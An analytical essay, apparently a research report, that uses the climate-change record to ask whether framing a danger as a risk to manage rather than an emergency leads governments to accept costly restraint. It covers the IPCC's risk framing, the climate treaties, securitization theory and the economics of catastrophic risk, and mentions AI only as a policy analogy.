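# Climate change as a test of whether treating a danger as a risk to manage produces costly restraint

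## Climate change, restraint and what is being tested

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting shifts in weather, ice and sea level. Its main cause today is carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, though methane and other greenhouse gases contribute. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries, so a tonne emitted in Poland warms Peru as much as a tonne emitted in Peru. Governments can respond by mitigation (reducing emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air) and by adaptation (adjusting to a warmer climate to limit the harm, for instance with sea walls or hardier crops). They have negotiated over both for more than three decades. Borenstein (2026), in *UN projections say world is losing ground*, reported a UN estimate that the world will be 2.6°C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation even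 if every country keeps its promises.

Mitigation is politically awkward because its costs come early and may not fall on the people who gain most. If a government closes a coal mine or taxes petrol, miners and drivers feel it within months. Some benefits, above all cleaner air, also come quickly, but the temperature responds slowly. According to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements*, the difference in warming between a low-emission and a high-emission future would begin to stand out from natural variability within around 20 years. That is four or five elections in most democracies, and the people who gain most may live in another country or not yet be born.

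Priyadarshi Shukla, then an IPCC co-chair, told reporters that limiting warming to 2°C or below would leave world GDP "just a few percentage points lower in 2050" than current policies would, before counting any avoided damage (Euronews, 2022). But that world average can include a coal town that loses most of its income.

How people describe the problem may affect whether they accept such costs. A framing presents an issue as a certain kind of problem, which suggests who should act and how. Someone who treats climate change as a risk might say, "Warming makes floods and crop failures more likely, so we should cut emissions steadily, prepare for what we cannot avoid, and weigh each measure against its cost." Someone who treats it as an emergency might say, "Climate change threatens our survival, so we must act now, with measures we would never accept in normal times." In *Securitisation and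 'riskification'*, Corry named the risk approach riskification to distinguish it from securitization, which treats an issue as a threat to survival.

People who want to slow or limit the development of dangerous AI look to climate change because the two problems are similar. In both, whoever holds back gives something up now, the harm averted is uncertain and would fall on everyone, and a rival may carry on regardless. Those who want to limit AI must also choose whether to describe the danger as a risk or as an emergency. AI has no long record against which to check that choice, but climate change has one of more than thirty years.

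### The scientific panel and the three treaties

The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate science for governments. Thousands of researchers volunteer to review the published literature, in working groups on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation. A full assessment takes five to seven years. The sixth ended in March 2023, and the IPCC plans to complete the seventh by late 2029. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the panel. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, give the panel's working norm as "policy relevant, never policy prescriptive". The panel can report what a given path would cost and what harm it would prevent, and governments decide whether to take it.

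They negotiate those decisions under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), concluded in 1992 and in force since 1994. The parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system" (United Nations, 1992). All parties must publish inventories of their emissions and draw up programmes for mitigation and adaptation.

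Industrialised countries accepted somewhat more, in careful wording. One sub-paragraph obliges them to adopt policies that limit emissions, "recognizing" that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. The next sub-paragraph specifies 1990 levels, but only as an aim to bear in mind when reporting. The text does not oblige any country to reach 1990 levels by 2000. According to United Nations University's *The climate change convention*, the European Community, Japan and most other countries had advocated that target, the United States had opposed it, and it went into the treaty as a voluntary goal.

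The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for thirty-seven industrialised countries and the European Community, on average five per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* says that the earlier convention "encouraged" these countries to stabilise emissions, while the protocol "commits" them. A country that exceeded its allowance could buy spare allowances from another, or pay for reductions in a developing country through the Clean Development Mechanism. The protocol also had a compliance body with an enforcement branch. Developing countries, including China and India, accepted no new limits. Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, recounts that when the parties turned to the period after 2012, it soon became clear that relatively few countries would accept another round of Kyoto targets.

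Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. The parties share a goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to stay within 1.5°C. Their binding duties are mostly procedural. A country must prepare an NDC, report on progress, and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of" achieving it, but has no legal duty to succeed. The agreement relies on publicity instead of enforcement. Experts review each country's reports, and a stocktake every five years assesses how far all the pledges together fall short. Bodansky (2016) describes how much weight governments put on the difference between an expectation and an obligation. The last issue they settled in Paris was a drafting error in one provision, which said "shall" where the negotiators had meant "should". They changed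 it back before adopting the text.

The International Court of Justice has since read the agreement more strictly. In July 2025, its judges concluded that nations can be held legally accountable for their emissions (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2025, *ICJ*). The court also rejected large emitters' argument that a country may put whatever it likes in its NDC. However, the opinion is advisory and not binding in itself.

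The Kyoto Protocol set fixed emissions limits for a few dozen countries, while the Paris Agreement covers nearly every country but requires each only to try to limit its emissions.

### What counts as costly restraint

Counting treaties, pledges or speeches would not settle whether a framing has led anyone to give something up. Costly restraint means a measure that meets four conditions:

1. It imposes a visible near-term cost on those who adopt it. A petrol tax on a government's own voters qualifies. A promise about 2050 does not, and neither does a switch to a fuel that was already cheaper.
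2. It brings emissions below what they would otherwise have been. The comparison is with the likely course of events without the measure, which may differ a good deal from last year's figure.
3. It survives a change of government or a price shock, such as a jump in the cost of gas.
4. It acts on the danger itself and not only on its consequences. A sea wall is expensive and lasts for decades, but it leaves the warming as it was. A carbon tax that merely drives a steelworks across the border fails here too.

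The definition is deliberately narrow. Solar panels that replace coal because they are cheaper reduce warming as effectively as a painful tax, and may matter more for the climate. But their adoption is little evidence of whether people will bear a cost because someone has convinced them of a danger.

The Kyoto Protocol shows that a country can meet its emissions target without costly restraint. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, examined the final accounts for 2008 to 2012. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, only nine emitted more than they had promised, and all 36 complied once emissions trading was counted. Together, the 36 countries emitted an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (GtCO2e) a year less than they had committed to.

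Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of that surplus to "hot air", the spare allowances of Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries, whose targets took 1990 as the base year and whose heavy industry collapsed soon afterwards. Those emissions would have fallen without the protocol. The surplus was also larger because the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew. Their participation would have cut it by about 1 billion tonnes a year. Removing either factor alone would not have put the group in breach, but together they add up to more than the whole surplus. Shishlov and colleagues did not estimate what domestic climate policies achieved, so some countries may well have made real and costly cuts that cannot be identified from the compliance figures.

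The American record illustrates the condition about survival. The United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify the convention, in 1992. Its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in six years took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). A month later it gave notice that it would leave the convention itself, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the date of departure as 27 February 2027. No other country has announced such an exit, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. A treaty commitment that one election can reverse is weak evidence of lasting restraint, although power plants built and state laws passed in the meantime may outlast it.

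### Other explanations for weak action

If restraint has been scarce, treating climate change as a risk to manage may not be the reason. At least four other factors could have led to much the same result, however governments had described the danger.

The best-known reason countries fail to cut emissions is free-riding. Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 and spares the world $200 of damage, 2 per cent of which the country would have suffered itself. The country pays $50 to avoid $4 of damage, so it does better to let others act, even though the cut would benefit the world as a whole. Since every country can make the same calculation, all of them may fail to cut emissions even when they all accept the science. Free-riding could explain why some countries stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, but a government may also stay out because the cuts are expensive at home.

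The cost of restraint depends largely on the substitutes for fossil fuels. Where clean power costs much more than coal, or a fuel has no good replacement, restraint is expensive however the danger is described. The 1992 climate convention accounts for this by requiring its parties to consider countries that have "serious difficulties in switching to alternatives" to fossil fuels.

Mitigation also faces organised opposition. Those who would lose from it are few and know who they are, so they can organise more easily than the many who would each gain a little. The opponents can be states as well as companies. COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, ran longer than any previous conference and ended without an overall agreement. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of parties blocked language on fossil fuels, which they could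 do because the conference decides by consensus. A larger group then rejected a text that left fossil fuels out. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations in that group.

The quarrel at COP31 in Antalya was also about money. Many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, including the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. Developed countries produced the largest share of past emissions, as the convention's preamble acknowledges, and its text calls economic development and the end of poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. A poor country may accept that the danger is grave and still refuse to pay for a problem that others made.

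These explanations can be partly distinguished from an effect of framing. If restraint depends on substitutes, it should grow as clean technology gets cheaper, whether a country describes climate change as a risk or an emergency. If opposition is the main obstacle, restraint should be weakest where the coal and oil industries are strongest. The separation is never complete, because framing might work through the same channels. A public that believes it faces an emergency may tolerate a higher price or lose patience with a lobby.

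### The limits of the test

The world has only one climate history, so researchers cannot rerun the years since 1988 with a wartime-style emergency body in place of the IPCC and compare the emissions. They can compare smaller units, such as cities that did and did not declare a climate emergency, or survey respondents who read different wordings. A clear result at that scale may not carry over to a treaty among nearly two hundred governments.

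Councils and campaigners also do not choose framings at random. A council that declares an emergency probably has greener voters than its neighbour and would have cut emissions faster anyway, which makes emergency language look more effective than it is. But if campaigners turn to emergency language only after milder appeals have failed, it will tend to appear in the hardest cases and look less effective than it is.

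The two framings are also hard to separate in practice. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice called climate change an "urgent and existential threat", a phrase that Dunne and colleagues put near the top of their report. The court also held states to a standard of "stringent" due diligence, which is how lawyers handle a serious risk. Under that standard, a government must take all appropriate care but need not guarantee a result. A study that assigned each official text to one framing would have trouble classifying this opinion.

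The evidence is also lopsided, because risk management has shaped climate institutions for decades, while emergency talk has seldom led to action. Oels (2012) reported that empirical analysis had found no sign of extraordinary measures in the climate case. If a government declares an emergency and then carries on as before, its emissions record is evidence about the value of the declaration. It is much weaker evidence about what an emergency would have achieved if voters and ministries had accepted it and acted on it.

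## What theories of security and of risk predict

Whether an audience accepts a claim of emergency is the central question for the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars named after the city where several of them worked. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out its theory most fully in *Security* (1998). They did not try to measure how grave a danger is. They asked how people come to treat it as a matter of security, and described a sequence:

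1. A speaker with enough standing to be heard, such as a president, presents an issue as a matter of security.
2. The speaker claims that it threatens the survival of something, and not merely its comfort or wealth.
3. The speaker says what must survive. Theorists call this the referent object. It is often a state, but it can be a national identity, an ecosystem or, in what they call macrosecuritization, humanity as a whole.
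4. An audience accepts the claim. Depending on the case, the audience may be a parliament, the public or other governments.
5. Acceptance allows measures that people would otherwise reject as illegitimate, such as suspending a law or bypassing normal procedure.

A speaker who calls something a threat but is not believed has made only a securitizing move. In the campaign against terrorism after September 2001, the public accepted the claim and emergency measures followed. George W. Bush told Congress that terrorists killed "to disrupt and end a way of life", and the United States expanded surveillance, tightened its borders and went to war. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, observe that nothing similar happened with climate change. Governments did not ration carbon at home or use cyberattacks to shut down polluting industries abroad. A common explanation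 is that climate change has no obvious enemy, but McLaren and Corry doubt that this is enough, since COVID-19 had none either and still led to emergency action. *Emergency measures*, a comparison of how leading supporters of the war on terror treated terrorism and climate change, gives more weight to the leaders' own beliefs.

The theory cannot be tested if exceptional measures are part of the definition. If a government declares a climate emergency and changes nothing, a defender of the theory can cite the lack of measures as proof that the audience never accepted the claim. No failure could then be evidence that emergency language is ineffective. In *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*, Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues quote a 2003 definition by Buzan and Wæver that avoids this circularity. Under that definition, acceptance makes it possible to call for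 exceptional measures, whether or not they are taken. A researcher can then look for acceptance in opinion polls or parliamentary votes, and check afterwards whether anyone gave anything up.

The Copenhagen School saw securitization as a failure to deal with an issue through normal democratic politics, as Oels (2013) explains in *Rendering climate change governable by risk*. The school preferred desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of the sequence of threat and defence and back into ordinary public argument. People can still fight elections over a desecuritized issue and spend a great deal of money on it. Scholars who use the theory tend to support strong climate policy but consider exceptional measures too politically harmful to justify, even for that purpose.

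In *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, Lentschig (2024) applies this idea to climate change, arguing that security talk makes governments protect themselves first and cooperate less, so wider public debate would serve the climate better. The evidence includes a case study of fisheries, in which states became less willing to cooperate once they treated the sea as a security matter. Lentschig also blames securitization for the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and the Paris Agreement being non-binding. That is doubtful, because the 1992 convention had already left the return to 1990 emission levels voluntary, about a decade before security language became common at the UN.

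### Governing the conditions that make harm possible

By 2012 several writers had suggested that risk was the new form of security. They said governments now took exceptional measures against merely potential dangers and kept those measures permanently. Corry disagreed, arguing that risk politics follows its own logic. In his view, scholars who believed that politicians had securitized climate change had misread a case of riskification.

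People act on the direct causes of harm under the logic of security, and on the conditions that make harm possible under the logic of risk. If a wooden town burns down, the direct cause is whoever dropped the match, while the conditions include timber walls, narrow streets and a poor water supply. The town can address direct causes by hiring watchmen and punishing arsonists, or conditions by rewriting its building code and enforcing it even in years without a fire. In the climate case, a flood or a border clash over water does harm directly, while the conditions include an economy that runs on coal and oil, and houses built on flood plains. Corry called such conditions constitutive causes of harm, and the effort to govern them "second-order" security politics.

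Threats and risks call for different kinds of politics. A government can deter or defeat an enemy, after which the emergency is over and normal rules can return. But it has to govern the conditions behind a risk indefinitely, through standards, taxes, planning and monitoring, most of which need ordinary legislation and the consent of people who are not frightened. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote Corry's expectation that riskification will tend to produce "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability".

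A country can reduce its vulnerability, however, without cutting emissions. Morsut and Engen name resilience, preparedness and adaptation as the usual tools of riskification. Von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2013) read the theory differently in *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* They give preventing climate change itself as an example of acting on conditions, and dealing with the conflicts it provokes as an example of acting on direct causes. Both readings fit Corry's definition, because coal plants and badly sited houses are both conditions of future harm. Riskification should therefore lead to long-term programmes, but we cannot tell from the theory whether those programmes will act on the danger itself, as costly restraint requires.

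Neglect is also easily mistaken for riskification. A government that ignores climate change takes no exceptional measures either, so their absence cannot show that anyone is managing a risk. Evidence for riskification has to be positive, such as assessments, targets, and programmes with staff and money. Someone must also have argued for these, and Morsut and Engen note that Corry did not say who the riskifying actors are.

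Corry saw dangers as well as advantages in risk politics. Von Lucke and colleagues worry that people whom officials label "at risk" may become stigmatised and eventually seen as dangerous themselves. In *Governing the Climate in the Paris Era*, Steig (2025) reports a more general criticism from a growing literature that the dominant way of defining climate change narrows the range of solutions and rules out the most far-reaching ones.

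### Where threat and risk overlap

Officials often use the vocabularies of threat and risk at once. In *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security*, Odeyemi (2021) treats this as a common criticism of Corry's framework, because the two logics intersect and scholars should not study one at the expense of the other. In a doctoral thesis, *Climate Risk and Climate Security*, Odeyemi (2021) drew on meetings of the UN Security Council, the UNFCCC and the European Union between 2001 and 2019, and on interviews with ten experts, and found that the same network of experts, officials and diplomats had made both riskifying and securitizing moves.

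Even scholars who distinguish security from risk disagree about where to draw the line. In a table comparing the two, Odeyemi places the precautionary principle under securitization, next to the doctrine of preventive war, while Corry associates long-term precaution with riskification. The word "precaution" can mean either building in a safety margin or striking first, and these require very different politics.

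Oels distinguishes three kinds of risk management. Traditional risk management uses science to estimate probabilities and reduces the danger to a tolerable level. Managing through contingency assumes that shocks are unavoidable and tries to make people and systems resilient. Precautionary risk management aims to prevent a catastrophe by any means, even without scientific evidence, and may go as far as war. Von Lucke and colleagues would class this last kind as security, because in their view people have moved beyond risk management once they say that a danger must be avoided by any means. They therefore treat threat and risk as two ends of a scale.

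They also argue that the choice of what to protect shapes policy. The measures they associate with each combination are these:

| What people want to protect | Measures if they describe a threat | Measures if they describe a risk |
|---|---|---|
| A state or region | Political or military intervention where climate change stirs up conflict | Contingency plans, military readiness, resilience |
| Individuals and communities | Development aid, dams, relocation | Long-term mitigation, early warning, insurance |
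| The planet | A worldwide moratorium or tax on greenhouse gases | Tax incentives for energy efficiency and renewable power |

In this scheme, emergency language produces strong mitigation only when people want to protect the planet itself. Von Lucke and colleagues expected this framing to be less common than the others, because few states seemed likely to adopt such drastic measures. A general may sincerely call climate change a threat to national security and still ask only for better-defended bases.

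Another objection is that the Copenhagen School focused on the wrong activities when it studied security. Drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, Oels argues that security consists largely of routine practices through which officials study and manage something as a danger. Security and disaster agencies can start to plan for droughts, floods and displaced people without a leader making a dramatic speech or a parliament suspending a law. Oels calls this the "climatization" of security, and describes its aim since 2007 as preparing for the effects of climate change that nobody has prevented.

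Whether climate change has been securitized depends heavily on the definition of securitization. Oels lists Maria Julia Trombetta among those who found that the securitization of climate change had failed, whereas von Lucke and colleagues list Trombetta among those who found that it had taken place. Both can be right. Security institutions changed some of their everyday work, but they didn't take exceptional measures such as a military attack on a polluting factory, which was one of Trombetta's examples.

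If Oels is right, security language may have had effects that a search for emergency laws would miss. But most of those effects would not count as costly restraint, because they deal with the consequences of climate change. McLaren and Corry note that where armed forces do try to cut emissions, they tend to choose ways that don't reduce military effectiveness.

Chmutina and colleagues found something similar in Britain. They studied 70 official documents and held an eight-hour focus group with 23 security experts and senior policymakers. They concluded that when the government described climate change as a "risk multiplier", existing methods of adaptation seemed good enough, so officials could do more of the same and avoid difficult and expensive change. The study interprets texts and conversations, and it does not compare Britain with a country that used other language. Britain had also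 passed a Climate Change Act in 2008 with a target of cutting emissions by 80 per cent by 2050, so risk language did not prevent an ambitious goal.

Opponents of climate policy can use emergency language too. McLaren and Corry describe a form of security politics that treats rapid mitigation, climate protest or migration as a threat to a way of life that depends on fossil fuels. They trace it to George H. W. Bush's position at the 1992 Earth Summit that the American way of life was "not up for negotiation". They argue that governments have since taken exceptional measures against climate protesters and migrants but not against emissions. Campaigners who persuade the public that the times call for exceptional measures cannot control which measures it will accept.

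### How much effort a risk justifies

Calling something a risk does not settle how much anyone should spend on it. Traditional risk management aims for a "tolerable" level of risk, which according to Oels depends on weighing economic costs against benefits. Von Lucke and colleagues ask for whom it is tolerable, since the worst effects will first hit poor people in developing countries, while some rich countries may gain from milder weather. People who agree on whose losses count must still estimate how likely each outcome is and decide how much weight to give the distant future. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $2 today, compared with about $37 at 1 per cent.

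William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, built DICE, the best-known model for making such choices explicit. In DICE, emissions warm the planet, warming reduces economic output, and cutting emissions costs money. The model searches for the path of emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare over time, after discounting. On that path, cutting the last tonne costs as much as the damage it prevents. The first cuts are cheap and clearly worth making, but each further cut costs more, so the optimal path allows some warming that the world could have avoided.

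The optimal path depends heavily on the model's inputs. In the version Nordhaus presented in his 2018 Nobel lecture, it led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. In 2023, Lint Barrage and Nordhaus revised the discount rates, the damage estimates and much else, and warming on the optimal path stayed below 3°C.

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard University, argued in 2009 that calculations of this kind can miss what matters most, the small chance of extreme warming. Nobody knows exactly how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Very high values are unlikely, but the evidence is too thin to rule them out. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can give the probability distribution a fat tail, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

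Suppose that each time warming doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls to one-eighth and the damage rises eightfold. Outcomes between 3°C and 6°C then add as much to the expected damage as those between 6°C and 12°C, or between 12°C and 24°C, so the total grows without limit as hotter outcomes are included. Under a bell curve, which has a thin tail, probability eventually falls much faster than damage rises, and the extreme outcomes add almost nothing.

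A simpler case shows how a small change in the tail can reverse the advice. Imagine a programme of emission cuts that costs 2 per cent of world income. Without it, ordinary warming will cost 1 per cent of income, unless there is a catastrophe, which will cost 50 per cent and has probability *p*. The programme prevents both. The expected loss without it, as a percentage of income, is:

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 50 = 1 + 49*p*

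If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 1.49 per cent of income, and a programme that costs 2 per cent is not worth the money. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 3.45 per cent, and the programme is well worth the money. The programme breaks even at a probability of 1 in 49, or about 2 per cent. Two careful analysts could easily disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is 1 per cent or 5 per cent.

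This calculation treats losing half of all income as fifty times as bad as losing 1 per cent. Most people would think it worse, because each further dollar lost matters more as a person gets poorer. Economists often represent this by assuming that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. The programme then becomes worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is about 1.5 per cent. If the catastrophe would destroy 99 per cent of income, about 0.2 per cent is enough, and the required probability approaches zero as the possible loss approaches all income. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" generalises this result. If the probability distribution of losses has a fat enough tail and welfare falls without limit as income nears zero, the expected loss has no upper bound, and the recommendation depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail.

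Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under narrow assumptions about the tail and about people's aversion to loss. People accept small risks of death every day for modest gains, which they would not do if they gave extreme losses unlimited weight. Weitzman thought economists should be less confident in their optimal paths and should treat mitigation partly as insurance against disaster, but he did not conclude that the world should spend without limit.

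The risk of catastrophe justifies a costly programme only if the programme greatly reduces that risk. Suppose the programme prevents ordinary warming but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 5 per cent to 4. The world then pays 2 per cent of income for the programme and still faces an expected loss of 2 per cent from catastrophe. The total is 4 per cent, compared with 3.45 per cent for doing nothing.

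Nordhaus and Weitzman both treated climate change as a risk, but Nordhaus's approach recommends gradual cuts in emissions, while Weitzman's can justify very large ones. If governments that spoke of risk did little, they may have used a form of risk analysis that gave catastrophe hardly any weight.

### Predictions to set against the record

None of these scholars published a forecast in the form needed here, so the table below shows what their theories imply. The securitization column applies only where an audience has accepted that there is an emergency. Its entry on durability is uncertain because public fear may fade within a few years, but governments may keep exceptional powers long afterwards.

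| | Securitization | Riskification | Security through routine practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast, once the audience accepts the threat | Slow, through assessments, targets and rules | Gradual, as agencies revise their plans |
| Cost accepted | High, because survival seems at stake | No fixed level: modest if analysts give catastrophe little weight, high if they give it a lot | Low, mostly within existing budgets |
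| Durability | Uncertain: measures may end with the fear or become permanent | Long, though new estimates may change the level of effort | Long, because few people notice or contest the measures |
| Type of measure | Exceptional action against a direct cause, such as rationing, bans or force | Standards, taxes and planning, which may reduce emissions or only vulnerability | Preparedness, resilience and military planning |
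| Side effects | Weaker democratic control, less cooperation between states, emergency measures against the wrong target | A "tolerable" level that suits the powerful, stigma for groups labelled at risk | Attention moves from emissions to their consequences, with little public scrutiny |

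## How the IPCC came to describe climate change as a risk to manage

The IPCC is a natural first test of the predictions for riskification because it exists to assess a long-term danger. But it did not at first describe climate change as a risk to manage. In the 1980s, some scientists wanted to detect the global warming trend and then control it, while others wanted to help particular societies manage the risks of drought, flood and heat. Pearce and Mahony cite Chris Russill's argument that the first approach prevailed, partly because global climate models had become influential and partly because people in American energy politics already thought in terms of managing global trends.

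Chapman, Coughlan de Perez and van Aalst (2017), in *Climate Risk Management*, traced the word "risk" through the IPCC's reports. They found that IPCC authors rarely used it in the 1990 volume on impacts, and in 1995 used it mainly for threats to health. In 2001 they still used "risk" and "impact" interchangeably.

Meanwhile, economists working on the 1995 report had tried to settle climate policy by cost-benefit analysis, comparing the money value of climate damage with the cost of cutting emissions. They could not agree on how to discount future damage, and quarrelled over how to value lives in rich and poor countries. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, recount that governments and IPCC authors gave up on a worldwide calculation for the time being. In 2001 the working group on mitigation asked the more modest question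 of "what is the best course for the near term", given the expected warming and the uncertainty about it.

The IPCC named this approach in *Climate Change 2007* (2007), writing that responding to climate change involves "an iterative risk management process that includes both mitigation ...". It defined risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its consequences, and asked for information about unlikely but severe outcomes as well as the most likely ones.

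A special report on extreme events followed in 2012, combining research on disasters with research on adaptation. Chapman and colleagues credit it with establishing climate risk management as a framing for the IPCC's later work. Two years later, Working Group II built its whole report on impacts and adaptation around risk. Its co-chair Chris Field told Reuters that climate change "is really a challenge in managing risks". *The IPCC's risky talk on climate change* (Painter, 2014) counted more than 230 uses of the word "risk" in the 26-page summary for policymakers, compared with 40 in the 2007 summary.

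Field and three co-authors later explained the choice in *Understanding and responding to danger from climate change* (Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2016). They argued that the language of risk covers improbable disasters as well as probable ones, and allows for disagreement about which losses matter most. It also connects climate change to methods that insurers, businesses and security agencies already use.

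For the sixth assessment, a group of IPCC authors and officials tried to make all three working groups use the word "risk" in the same way. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) defined it as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems". The IPCC did not formally review or endorse this guidance, which was new mainly in giving the risks of responding to climate change the same standing as the risks of climate change itself. For example, a policy may fail, or energy crops may take land that people need for food. A sensible government wants to know about such risks before it acts, but the wider definition also lets an opponent of a carbon tax use the IPCC's own vocabulary to describe the tax as a risk.

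Reisinger and colleagues left it to individuals and societies to judge whether a risk is "manageable, intolerable or existential". So when the IPCC calls climate change a risk, it is not denying that climate change might threaten survival.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Since 2012, IPCC authors have explained the risk of climate impacts as the result of three things. The hazard is the harmful event or trend, such as a flood. Exposure means the people, buildings and ecosystems in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. Suppose a river has a 1 per cent chance each year of flooding 1,000 homes, and a flood does $50,000 of damage to each. The expected loss is:

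0.01 × 1,000 × $50,000 = $500,000 a year

If warming doubles the chance of a flood, the expected loss rises to $1 million. The town can bring it back to $500,000 by moving half the homes, which reduces exposure, or by flood-proofing them so that each suffers half the damage, which reduces vulnerability. But its own emissions are too small for cutting them to noticeably lower the chance of a flood. An official who thinks about risk this way has a strong reason to spend the town's money on adaptation, which does not count as costly restraint.

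The 2014 report put adaptation and mitigation on a common scale. Its authors judged how serious each risk would be at different times, with current and with much greater efforts to adapt. Mach and colleagues converted 97 of these judgements into scores from 0 to 5, and the averages were as follows:

| Period and warming | Current adaptation | High adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 2.1 | 1.5 |
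| 2030–2040 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 2080–2100, at 2°C | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 2080–2100, at 4°C | 4.3 | 3.4 |

On these averages, a 4°C world with as much adaptation as possible is about as risky as a 2°C world with only today's level of adaptation. This does not show that adaptation can replace mitigation, because the scores average very different dangers, from lost coral reefs to failed harvests, and Mach and colleagues warn that risk levels are not necessarily comparable between regions or sectors. Risk also rises from today's level in every long-term case, even with the most adaptation.

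### The burning embers

In 2001 IPCC authors introduced a diagram of coloured bars, nicknamed "burning embers", to help governments judge how much warming is dangerous. Each bar shows how one kind of risk grows as the world warms. There are five:

- harm to unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs
- extreme weather
- the unequal distribution of harm
- total damage worldwide
- large-scale events such as the collapse of an ice sheet

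The bars run from white through yellow to red, with purple added in 2014 for very high risk. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues report in *Burning Embers* that the original authors avoided green because it might suggest safety.

As research has advanced, the IPCC's "burning embers" diagrams have mostly shown risks rising at lower temperatures. In 2001, the IPCC judged that the risk of large-scale events would become high at about 5.5°C of warming. By 2018 it had lowered that threshold to below 2°C, largely because of new evidence about ice sheets. But in 2014 it placed the risk from extreme weather at slightly higher temperatures than before, probably in part because it had begun to require evidence that climate change had caused the impacts.

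Critics complained that authors chose the temperature boundaries by discussion and did not document how. The 2007 summary left the diagram out, after what Chapman and colleagues describe as strong objections from some states. For a 2019 report on land, eight authors followed a stricter procedure. They gave their estimates separately, saw one another's answers without names, revised their own, and then argued until they agreed. Others can now check how the eight authors reached each boundary, although the boundaries still depend on their judgement.

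### Acting, observing and revising

"Iterative" means that people act on what they know, observe the results and revise their plans. Flood planners in the Netherlands and New Zealand work this way. They estimate how much change a measure can withstand, watch for signs that the limit is approaching, and prepare the next measure in time. Lempert and colleagues stress that planners must also avoid lock-in, meaning early choices that prevent later correction, such as building a coal plant to run for forty years.

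Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, which makes late correction especially expensive. If the world could emit only twenty more years' worth of carbon dioxide at today's rate, a straight-line decline starting now could take forty years to reach zero, because emissions would average half of today's level. If the world instead kept emitting at today's rate for ten years, only ten years' worth would be left, and emissions would have to reach zero over the next twenty years, with yearly cuts twice as large. Risk management can therefore justify acting early, before anyone knows exactly how bad the damage will be.

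But the promise to revise a policy later can serve as a reason to do little now. In 2002 George W. Bush set a goal of cutting American emissions per dollar of output by 18 per cent over ten years. His administration expected a fall of 14 per cent without new measures, and the goal allowed total emissions to keep rising. Bush promised to consider further measures in 2012, three years after he left office, if progress fell short and sound science justified them.

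### How much the wording influenced policy

In 2014, British newspapers often repeated the IPCC's language of risk but rarely its language of risk management. Painter searched 106 British press reports from the three days around the Working Group II launch. The word "risk" appeared in 84, but "risk management" in only three. This word search was preliminary, and a journalist can convey the idea without the phrase. One *Guardian* writer compared climate action to buying insurance. Still, most readers probably learned more about the dangers than about managing them.

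Chapman and colleagues looked for influence on policy and found mostly adaptation measures, such as early warnings of disease and a heatwave plan in England. Those examples do not show that the IPCC's wording was the cause. England first published a heatwave plan in 2004, eight years before the report on extremes. Zommers and colleagues say that IPCC reports informed the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, but European environment ministers had endorsed a 2°C limit in 1996, before the burning embers diagram existed. The IPCC may have strengthened the case for a goal that politicians had already chosen.

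The special report on 1.5°C is more likely to have had influence. Governments asked for it in Paris, and the IPCC published it in October 2018. The report found that holding warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030. Emissions would then have to reach net zero around 2050, with people removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

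Some of these findings went into law almost directly. Within days of publication, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target of cutting emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. In May 2019 they recommended net zero for all greenhouse gases, and Parliament adopted it the next month. That year New Zealand set a target of cutting methane from livestock and waste by 24 to 47 per cent by 2050, a range it took from the report's scenarios.

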